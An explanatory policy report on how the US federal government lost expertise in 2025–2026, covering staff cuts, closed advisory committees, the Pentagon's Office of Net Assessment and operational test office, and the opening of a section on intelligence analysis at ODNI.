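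The measured decline depends on the end date, because people who took the resignation offer stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working. The workforce at the 22 agencies had shrunk 3 percent by late June 2025 and 11.3 percent by January 10, 2026, after nearly all the deferred resignations had taken effect. The first detailed data OPM published, in January 2026, ran only to November and left out some of these resignations, MeriTalk reported.

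Sources also cover different groups of employees. GAO's totals exclude USAID, which did not supply data and lost about 95 percent of its staff. OPM's totals exclude the Postal Service, the State Department's foreign service and most of the large intelligence agencies, including the CIA, according to its *Data Sources* (2026). The official totals therefore miss most of the people who write national intelligence estimates. They also miss the staff of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which employs many economists. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) uses OPM's records but counts only permanent employees.

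| Source | Period | Who is counted | Left | Hired | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeriTalk, citing OPM | Jan. 20 to Nov. 2025 | OPM's database | 322,049 | n/a | nearly 220,000 |
| Haddad | 2025 | Permanent staff only | 317,000 | 81,000 | 235,000 |
| GAO | Dec. 2024 to Jan. 2026 | 22 large agencies | 377,722 | 127,360 | 255,971 |
| Partnership for Public Service | Jan. 20, 2025 to Jan. 2026 | OPM's database | 386,826 | 122,598 | 264,228 |
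| Moynihan and colleagues | Jan. 2025 to Aug. 2026 | OPM's database | n/a | n/a | about 280,000 |
| OPM | Jan. 20, 2025 to Sept. 2026 | OPM's database | n/a | n/a | 258,108 |

(The Partnership's net loss is its departures minus its hires.)

OPM's figure of 258,108 is the latest official total. *Workforce Size & Composition* (OPM, 2026) put the remaining workforce at 2,017,021 in September 2026.

Moynihan and colleagues describe their figure of 280,000 as a loss of 12.1 percent, which implies a starting workforce of about 2.31 million. So they seem to have compared headcounts on two dates, while OPM subtracted departures from hires. Known gaps in the data are too small to explain the whole difference of about 22,000 between the two figures. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) list about 10,000 Army employees missing from the September headcount and about 1,700 missing records of hires, departures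 and other personnel actions elsewhere in the Defense Department. The rest probably comes from the two methods and their starting dates.

OPM's total for September 2026 is lower than the Partnership's for January, possibly in part because of temporary hiring. Haddad found that the permanent workforce shrank by about another 20,000 between January and August 2026, although people were by then leaving at about the usual rate.

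### Counting heads, occupations and doctorates

These totals don't show how much expertise left, though headcounts for single agencies are a little more informative. According to GAO's figures, the Education Department shrank by 46 percent, the National Science Foundation by 33 percent, the EPA by 24 percent and the Labor Department by 23 percent, while the Department of Homeland Security shrank by less than 1 percent. But these percentages don't show how many of the people who left were economists or other experts.

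Counting departures by occupation would answer that question, and OPM's website lets users filter them by job category, but neither GAO nor the Partnership reports separate government-wide losses for economists or statisticians. The closest published figure for policy analysts comes from Haddad, who found that the Department of Health and Human Services lost about 35 percent of its management analysts in 2025. Management analysts study how well programs and offices are run, though some do mostly administrative work.

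Almost none of the department's management analysts took the resignation offer. Most of those who left retired or were laid off. So an analytic group could lose a third of its members in other ways, even though resignations dominate the national totals. At the Internal Revenue Service, by contrast, 31 percent of tax examiners left, mainly through deferred resignations. Some related occupations grew. The Partnership found 38 percent more employees in investigative analysis in January 2026 than in September 2024.

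Doctorates are a more direct sign of specialized training. In January 2026, Monica Hersher and Jeffrey Mervis reported in the journal *Science* that 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* gives the same number. The departure rate was three times that of the Biden administration's last year, according to Minding the Campus' *10,000 PhDs* (2026), a skeptical commentary on the *Science* article.

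That commentary argues that the departures were no national emergency because decades of government policy had produced a surplus of scientists. A surplus should make it easy for agencies to recruit new scientists, but the American Institute of Physics found that people hired in 2025 made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at agencies that oversee science (AIP (2026)).

The count of doctorates has other weaknesses as a measure of lost analysis. It doesn't subtract new hires, and it includes laboratory scientists as well as people who write assessments. It also leaves out many economists and policy analysts, who may have a master's degree or a doctorate in another field.

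### Counting years of service

Hersher and Mervis also added up the years that the departing scientists had spent in government, a total of 106,636, or an average of about ten and a half years each. Adding up years can give a very different picture from counting people.

Suppose an office has ten analysts, with 30, 28, 25, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 2 years of service, for a total of 120 years. If the three most senior analysts leave, the office loses 30 percent of its people and 69 percent of its service years. If the three newest leave instead, it loses only 7 percent of its service years.

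| | Analysts | Total service | Average service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any departures | 10 | 120 years | 12 years |
| After the three most senior leave | 7 | 37 years | 5.3 years |
| After the three newest leave | 7 | 112 years | 16 years |

Average length of service can mislead, because it rises from 12 years to 16 when the newest analysts leave, even though the office has only lost people. Hiring can also hide a loss of experience. If the office replaces its three most senior analysts with recruits, it has ten people again but only 37 years of service among them. The Economic Research Service's staff numbers recovered after its move, which hid a similar loss.

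Total years of service probably overstate the expertise lost when senior people leave, because an analyst is unlikely to learn as much in the thirtieth year as in the third. If nobody gains anything useful after ten years, the office starts with 67 useful years, of which the three most senior analysts account for 45 percent and the three newest for 12 percent. The ten-year limit is arbitrary, but any such limit lowers the senior analysts' share.

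An office can lose its newest analysts in the same year as its most experienced ones. This reduces future expertise too, since some of the new analysts would have become senior analysts in the 2040s. The share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9 percent in September 2024 to 7.9 percent in January 2026, according to the Partnership, and the number of student trainees dropped sharply.

Published figures do not show clearly whether older employees left at a higher rate than younger ones. The Partnership writes that the share of employees aged 50 and over fell, but the percentages it gives rise from 35.7% in September 2024 to around 40% in January 2026. Moynihan and colleagues cite the same page but give the two percentages in the opposite order. Years of service would be a better guide to lost expertise than age, since a 55-year-old may have joined the government recently.

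### Replacement

A departure does less lasting harm if someone else takes over the work. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the people whom agencies did not replace matter more than the number who left. GAO's figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison:

| Agency | Left | Hired | Hires per 100 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 27,934 | 25,728 | 92 |
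| Commerce | 10,591 | 3,698 | 35 |
| Health and Human Services | 21,438 | 2,884 | 13 |
| EPA | 4,463 | 429 | 10 |
| NASA | 4,646 | 412 | 9 |
| Labor | 3,679 | 285 | 8 |
| National Science Foundation | 621 | 41 | 7 |
| All 22 agencies | 377,722 | 127,360 | 34 |

Overall, agencies hired about one person for every three who left. The EPA, NASA, the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation, which do a lot of scientific or statistical work, hired at most one for every ten. These rates include temporary staff, and a new hire may do a different job from the person who left.

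In August 2026 the Partnership tried to match new employees to the jobs that people had left through deferred resignation. It concluded that agencies had filled about 20,600 of them (Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM, defending the cuts as real and lasting, disputed the findings and replied that even on the Partnership's numbers, agencies had not replaced around 85 percent of the people who left this way. That percentage also matters for expertise, because it means that most of those who left had no successor to learn the job.

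### What the measures miss

All these measures treat people with the same degree or length of service as interchangeable. Suppose that only the analyst with eight years of service in the ten-person office can run the model behind its main forecast. If that analyst left, the office would lose 10 percent of its staff and 7 percent of its service years, and it might have to stop producing the forecast. The analyst with 30 years of service might be the best in the office, or might have stopped learning long ago. Nobody could tell which from personnel records, because they list job titles and dates but not what each person can do.

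They also show little about how analysts check one another's work. If two people in an office understand a subject, one can review the other's draft. If one leaves, the office loses half its experts on that subject and has nobody qualified to review the other's drafts.

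## Expert advisory committees ended or emptied in 2025

Federal advisory committees are panels of outside experts who advise agencies under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. They exist partly to critique agencies' work, and an office can still turn to them when it loses the only person who could review a draft. In 2025 the administration closed more than 150 of these committees and dismissed every member of several others, so many agencies lost outside reviewers in the same year that they lost staff.

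### How the Act works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers almost any group that a president or agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Before the group can meet, the agency must file a charter stating its purpose, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may improperly influence their advice. The agency must announce meetings in advance, keep detailed minutes, and open meetings to the public unless it gives written reasons for closing them.

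Officials make the decisions, but the committees' advice can matter a great deal. In Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer who follows the EPA's clean air committee recalls calling agreement with its recommendations "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for an EPA rule to survive in court.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act calls for keeping the number of committees "to the minimum necessary", and most charters lapse after two years unless renewed. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023 and found that statutes required 58 percent of them. An executive order cannot abolish a committee that a statute requires, but an agency can leave its seats empty. A federal employee must also attend every meeting, so a committee cannot work without some agency staff.

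### What outside members add

Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, served on a committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on infections in hospitals. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Babcock explains that CDC staff know the research but do not work in hospitals, so they may not see how hard a recommendation is to carry out. The administration closed the committee while it was working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads between patients.

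Outsiders can also oppose a project more freely than employees whose careers depend on its sponsor. Juan Meza, an applied mathematician, recalled that one committee told Energy Department leaders not to make a supercomputer investment they wanted, and the leaders reluctantly agreed. Even when officials reject such advice, the public record shows that they received it.

Panels that meet a few times a year cannot replace permanent staff. They can question the baseline in a regulatory analysis, but agency staff have to build and fix it.

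### The closures and dismissals

Benjamine Huffman, the acting homeland security secretary, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office. Huffman's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). Those dismissed included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major cybersecurity incidents (Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025)). In late 2024 the board had opened an inquiry into how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking group, broke into nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Stopping that inquiry is hard to reconcile with the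 memo's emphasis on national security.

Eight days later the EPA dismissed everyone on its Science Advisory Board and its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. According to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*, a spokesperson said the agency wanted to reverse the "politicization" of both panels under President Biden, which their dismissed chairs disputed. *‘Do what y’all need to do’* (Reilly, 2025) reports that internal emails contain almost no written explanation for the dismissals. *EPA fires science advisers* (Reilly, 2025) notes that the Biden administration had taken a similar approach to the panels.

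The EPA did not name a new clean air committee until March 9, 2026 (EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026)). It named the new Science Advisory Board in April. Both panels therefore had no members for more than a year, during which the agency also dismantled its research office.

On February 19, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end six named committees. The White House order, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), also gave presidential advisers 30 days to list others they considered "unnecessary", but did not define the word. One of the six, on long COVID, had never met.

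Other closures followed within days. The Labor Department ended the technical committee that advised the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on collecting and analyzing data, saying the committee had completed its mission (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*). The Commerce Department ended 14 committees on February 28 and gave much the same reason (Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*). The committees it closed in early 2025 included the Census Scientific Advisory Committee, which advised on how to run the census and other population surveys.

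The BLS committee had not completed its mission. Susan Houseman, the economist who chaired it, told Bloomberg Law that the committee was helping BLS modernize its surveys as fewer people answered them. When fewer businesses respond, the monthly jobs figure depends more on statistical choices, which outside specialists are well placed to question. This outside review ended before the statistical agencies had felt the full effect of their staff losses. Former members of the census committee now meet independently and publish recommendations, but no federal official has to attend.

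In April the administration ended a panel on the dangers of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft, although the Transportation Department had asked to keep it. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine panel in June. In August NASA closed five science committees, and the Energy Department closed six, which it later replaced with one. Persis Drell, the physicist who chairs the new Energy Department committee, says she understands researchers' concerns and wants to show that the committee is listening. Meza doubts that one group can know enough about all the fields the six covered.

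In April 2026, the administration dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees and advises the National Science Foundation. The White House said a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had raised constitutional doubts about the board because the Senate does not confirm its members.

### Committees and meetings before and after

Bloomberg Law counted about 160 advisory committee terminations in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, or 15 percent of all committees. Six of these came under President Biden. Nearly a third of the terminations went against the recommendation of the overseeing agency. The count comes from the official committee database kept by the General Services Administration (GSA), which relies on agencies to report their own information.

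Other groups have counted meetings. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, an analysis reprinted from the journal *Nature*, covers the science agencies. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counts meeting days at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees* covers the Transportation Department. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published the latest estimate of how many committees remain.

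| Measure | Before | After | Source for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, all agencies | 1,021 (fiscal 2023) | More than 750 (July 2026) | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Committees ended per year | 39 (average since 1997) | About 160 (fiscal 2025) | Bloomberg Law |
| Committees created per year | 47 (average since 1997) | 6 (2025) | Bloomberg Law |
| Open meetings, Health and Human Services | 255 (ten-year average) | 91 (2025) | Scientific American |
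| Meetings, NASA | 35 (ten-year average) | 10 (2025) | Scientific American |
| Meeting days, FDA | 41 (2024) | 15 (2025) | Public Citizen |
| Meetings, Transportation Department | 186 (2017) | 19 (2025) | Eno Center for Transportation |

The number of meetings fell much more steeply than the number of committees, so counting only closures understates the change. New administrations often pause committees while they choose members, but the Transportation Department held almost ten times as many meetings in the first year of Trump's first term as in 2025.

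Some of the closed committees' work continues, so the number of closures overstates the loss. The National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications and gave much of their work to temporary panels of outside scientists. The Act's rules on balance and openness do not apply to these panels. Christoph Buettner, who chaired one of the old boards and now leads one of the new panels, thinks the reviews have become worse.

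The total number of advisers is harder to compare. The committees had about 72,200 members and held 7,421 meetings in fiscal year 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*. GSA's public dashboard, *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Data*, leaves out the current year. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in July 2026 that the database's records of terminated committees stopped at 2024, although Bloomberg Law had found preliminary 2025 figures there nine months earlier.

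### The vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. Health Secretary Kennedy accused its members of conflicts of interest and called the panel a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry. He then appointed new members and promised they would bring outside scrutiny. Scientists and medical organizations objected that several, like Kennedy, had a history of promoting doubts about vaccines.

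The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued over the new appointments and over changes to the recommended vaccine schedule. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointees, ruling that their selection had probably violated the Act's requirement of fair balance. The health department later rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus on vaccine risks. The administration appealed the ruling in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026).

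At a hearing in Boston on October 6, the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that the panel could not meet because the judge might block any new appointments too (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Sixteen months after Kennedy dismissed the old panel, the CDC had no working vaccine panel. The appeals judges had doubts about the ruling, and one judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

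This case suggests that the Act restricts how an agency fills a committee more than whether it keeps one. Kennedy probably could not have abolished the vaccine panel so easily if a statute required it, but many of the closed committees had no such protection. An agency also does not have to show that a committee is balanced if the committee has no members.

Courts can also enforce the Act against an agency that avoids the formal process. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright privately chose five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change to write a report on the subject. Two advocacy groups sued, and in January 2026 a court ruled in their favor. Emails disclosed in the case showed that the department published the report even though its in-house reviewers had called the findings "misleading" and "factually incorrect."

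### Cost, conflicts of interest and capture

The White House describes the committees it ended as "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", and some surely were. Carrie Wolinetz, who ran several advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, opposes the scale of the closures but agrees that some committees outlive their purpose and that agencies should review them regularly.

Ending the committees saves little money. All advisory committees together cost $367 million in fiscal year 2015, an average of about $364,000 each. At that average, ending the 160 closed committees would save about $58 million a year at 2015 prices. OPM claims that the staff cuts save more than $40 billion a year. The committee estimate is rough, partly because GAO found that about 29 percent of the cost entries it checked for 11 committees did not match agency records.

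Many panels cost much less than the average. The Agriculture Department's fruit and vegetable committee spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flying members to Washington. One member, James Benson, said the department eventually cited financial constraints as the reason for closing the committee, although it was willing to meet online. Members of some panels receive around $200 per meeting day, while members of others receive only their travel costs.

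An earlier round of closures did not obviously save money. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to end a third of the committees that no statute or president required. By 1997 the total number of committees had fallen by a third, but their cost and the number of members on each had risen. GAO suggested that agencies had merged committees.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious complaint, because the leading experts on a drug or chemical have often worked for its maker. Federal rules generally require members appointed for their own expertise to report their financial interests and stay out of matters that affect those interests, unless the agency grants a waiver. Members who represent an industry or another group face looser rules, because their role is to argue for it. The financial reports are usually confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency enforces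 the rules well.

The health department could see its own advisers' reports, however, and could have removed or excused individual members with conflicts. Dismissing all 17 makes more sense if Kennedy was worried about capture, the tendency of a panel to adopt the outlook of the industry it advises on, even when its members have no money at stake. The questions members ask in public meetings give outsiders some evidence of whether a panel is captured, and outsiders lose that evidence when panels are closed or hold fewer open meetings.

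Replacing a panel does not necessarily make it more independent of industry. The EPA's new Science Advisory Board has 37 members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). A majority, 21, are academics, and five come from industry, including two from the chemical maker Chemours. That does not make it an industry board, but it is not obviously better protected against capture than the one it replaced.

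Brian Feinstein, who studies expert panels at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the closures puzzling because conservative presidents have often used advisory committees as a counterweight to career staff, appointing experts closer to their own views. A president who distrusts the staff's analysis therefore has a reason to keep the committees. Reviving them would take time, because an agency creating a committee on its own authority must consult GSA and explain why neither its staff nor an existing panel could do the work.

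## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, closed and reopened in 2025

The Pentagon had two offices that existed largely to give officials unwelcome advice. The Office of Net Assessment compared the US military with its rivals over decades, and the operational test office judged whether new weapons would work in combat. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment for about seven months and cut most of the civilian jobs in the test office.

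### How net assessment works

A net assessment is a long-range comparison of two militaries, usually those of the United States and its strongest rival. The official definition, in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), covers the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of US military capabilities relative to those of other countries. Intelligence estimates mostly describe the foreign side, but a net assessment considers both sides together because a strength matters little if the opponent can get around it.

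Analysts begin with forces and budgets, then consider things that are harder to count, such as each side's doctrine (its accepted ideas about how to fight), habits and weaknesses. Suppose one country has more warships and its rival has more long-range missiles. An analyst can't tell from the totals who has the advantage, because missiles are of little use against a moving ship unless their crews know where it is. The analyst would also ask how the rival finds ships and whether an attack could stop it from doing so. The result is a diagnosis of who is gaining and where each side is vulnerable, while other parts of the Pentagon work out how many ships to buy.

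Andrew Marshall, the office's first director, ran it from 1973 until January 2015. He told the staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom, according to Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there and defended the office in *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that officials in between could not block or weaken them.

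Krepinevich's main example is China. In the 1990s most people in Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community as it joined more of the world's institutions. The office's analysts studied China's leaders and concluded that the leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order.

The office later championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a possible war with China. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a plan in which stealthy bombers and submarines would destroy China's long-range surveillance radar before a larger naval assault. China's missiles depend on that radar to find distant ships, which is the kind of weakness a net assessment is meant to find. The Pentagon set up an office to develop Air-Sea Battle in 2011 and absorbed the concept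 into a broader one in 2015.

The Office of Net Assessment's overall effect is hard to judge. Its influence often depended on the defense secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s to develop faster ways of fighting with precision weapons.

### The closure and the October restoration

On March 13, 2025, Hegseth signed a memo "disestablishing" the office, which had about a dozen civilian employees and military officers. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, the memo moved the civilians to other "mission critical positions" in the department and sent the officers back to their services. It also cancelled all the office's contracts, many of them probably with Washington think tanks and research organizations.

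The memo gave the deputy defense secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). That is an odd aim for an office whose job was to look 20 or 30 years ahead. Few other offices look that far ahead, and the intelligence agencies have closed a forecasting group of their own.

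Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with lower standing and a smaller budget, The Washington Post reported on October 24. But the Pentagon's list of key officials, which its historical office updated in August 2026, still lists the office and the director's position as disestablished and doesn't mention the restoration.

The list may be out of date, or the new head may rank too low to appear on it. The previous director was a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who advise the secretary and deputy secretary directly. The Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties post moved to the list's section on former positions after an October 2025 memo removed its principal staff assistant status.

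The office is supposed to challenge conventional wisdom, so its rank matters. If its head now reports to another official, that official can soften or delay an assessment before the secretary reads it.

The closure probably destroyed less expertise than layoffs would have, because the department kept the civilian analysts and could send them back to the reopened office. How much of the old office survives depends on how many analysts returned and how much outside research the smaller budget can pay for.

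### The argument over waste

Before Hegseth closed the office, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told him in a letter of February 7, 2025, that it was failing in its mission and had "engaged in financial waste". Grassley asked for details of the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and of ten years of contracts. He later said that closing the office would save more than $20 million a year, according to The Independent.

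The New York Times put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million. Even the higher figure is about $1 in every $42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. A small office can still waste money, but the argument for closing this one has to be mainly about the quality of its work.

*Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, pointed to contracts the office had given to someone the article called a key player in the "Russia collusion hoax", its term for allegations that Trump's 2016 campaign had worked with Russia. Bad contracts would be evidence of poor management, but weak evidence about the assessments that the office's own staff wrote.

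Other critics complained that the office too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats. Their complaint conflicts with Grassley's, because more time on current wars would have left less time for long-range assessments. In 2015, Ashton Carter, defense secretary under President Obama, chose Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall, partly to get more work on near-term threats.

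The office's defenders argue that it was cheap and often right when others were wrong. Krepinevich calls its cost "budget dust" by Pentagon standards and credits it with foreseeing the rivalry with China several decades ahead. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who leads a defense think tank, compared the present to the Cold War and objected to losing an office that had helped leaders through that period. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warned that the closure would push the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and could give China an advantage.

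The two sides are mostly discussing different decades. The China assessment dates from the 1990s, while Grassley asked what the office had produced since 2007, and the office could have declined in that time. Krepinevich also chose a famous success, and judging a forecaster fairly requires knowing the failed forecasts too. But in his letter, Grassley mostly requested evidence of neglect rather than providing it.

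Outsiders can hardly settle the question, because many of the reports were highly classified and some had only one or two readers. A list of titles and dates would show whether the office was still producing net assessments, but not whether they were good.

### The operational test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. According to CBS News, no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons programs, check whether tests are realistic and whether a weapon does what troops need.

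On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to keep only 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the department seven days to send layoff notices to the other civilians, put the office's senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

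Published accounts agree that 30 civilian positions remained but differ on the number before the cuts. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* counted 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. CBS News counted 118 civilian employees. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's count of 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled.

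| Source | Who is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Times | Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Breaking Defense, citing GAO | Filled civilian positions before, all positions after | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| CBS News | Civilian employees | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Breaking Defense, citing GAO | All civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The 51 percent figure is lower partly because it includes military staff, whose number could rise from 12 to 15. Vacancies explain the gap between 126 and 106. The count of 82 civilians may leave out people who had already accepted deferred resignation.

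Members of Congress and reporters most often cite a cut of about 74 percent. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, used the figure in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). It probably comes from the CBS count, since a drop from 118 civilians to 30 plus the senior leader is 74 percent.

The office later regained some positions, which these figures do not reflect. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the office's authorized civilian positions by area, and the rows add up to 30 in June 2025, after the order, and 45 in January 2026. That is a 50 percent increase, but still 64 percent below the original 126.

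The letter also cites a budget cut of almost 80 percent. That figure seems to be Hegseth's promised saving of $300 million divided by the office's cost of about $377 million, which would make it a planned cut. The administration's 2026 budget request doesn't include a cut that large. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* lists $348.7 million for operational testing in 2025 and requests $318.1 million for 2026, plus another $98 million. That would be a cut of 9 percent without the extra money, or an increase of 19 percent with it. Officials may have prepared the request before Hegseth's order, so it doesn't show what the office went on to spend. Warren and Norcross asked who had calculated the $300 million saving and how.

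### What the smaller test office can check

The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch some of the rest. The staff shrank faster, so the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two before the order to nearly six just after it. With 45 positions, the same 173 programs would mean about four each. These averages are rough, because not everyone in the office assesses weapons.

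Action officers told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in areas they didn't know well, or both. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. Breaking Defense named electronic warfare as one field lacking expertise. A reviewer without that expertise could confirm that a jamming test followed its plan but miss that the simulated enemy radar was too easy to jam.

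The end of contractor support also disrupted the office's access to its test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, managed the data under a contract. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository.

GAO also found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Its evidence of harm comes largely from the action officers, who have an interest in a larger staff. It did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught, but such a flaw might not appear until soldiers use the weapon in combat.

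Congress asked for a report on how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reported that the office had not submitted it by May. In their August letter, Warren and Norcross asked how the office would measure its performance, including on staff duties that automation and AI might supplement.

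### The removal of public test reports

By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. A defense official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities from the reports.

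AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts from many unclassified documents. This is a stronger reason to review what future reports disclose than to remove old ones, which had been public for years and could already have been copied by any serious adversary.

Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, suspects another motive. Murphy points out that the Pentagon cut the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Murphy also expects the interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile defense system to do badly in realistic tests. The timing doesn't prove intent, since Hegseth ordered the staff cuts more than a year before the reports disappeared.

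Congress can still receive the reports, but independent engineers and budget analysts have lost a regular source of test results that they could use to notice whether the smaller office has begun to miss problems.

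## Cuts to national intelligence analysis, May 2025 to November 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. It had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and little more than half that by late July 2026. About 20 people, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe, left its National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views into joint assessments. Many of the people who left ODNI in 2026 were on loan from other agencies and went back to them. In the autumn, a new director began asking some of them to return to ODNI.

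### How the agencies write a joint assessment

Congress created ODNI after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because investigators found that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had failed to share what they knew about al-Qaeda's plots. Agencies that share their evidence can still interpret it differently, and the council's job is to find out where they disagree and why.

The council's products range from full national intelligence estimates to short memos. ODNI has published declassified examples on subjects including climate change, the origins of COVID-19 and Iran's leadership. A national intelligence officer, a senior analyst responsible for one region or subject, oversees each product. Council staff usually write the first draft, using reporting from all the agencies. Analysts at the agencies then challenge the draft's evidence and wording, a stage called coordination, before any agency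 records a dissent.

Reviewers also check the draft's tradecraft, meaning how well the analysts handled their evidence. The agencies' common standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty and keep political considerations out. The standards also define words for likelihood, so that "probably" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent.

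Emily Harding writes in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* that a short memo for the whole intelligence community normally takes about a month. She writes that dissents are fairly common, and that the agencies learned to encourage them after the mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons. She also observes that agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they collected themselves. An agency working alone might not notice that bias in its own reports.

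### The Venezuela assessment

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for a joint assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The administration wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act, which applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. Its legal case would be much stronger if Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

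In late February, the council delivered its assessment that the government was most likely not giving the gang orders. President Trump invoked the Act on March 15 anyway, and The New York Times reported the council's conclusion five days later.

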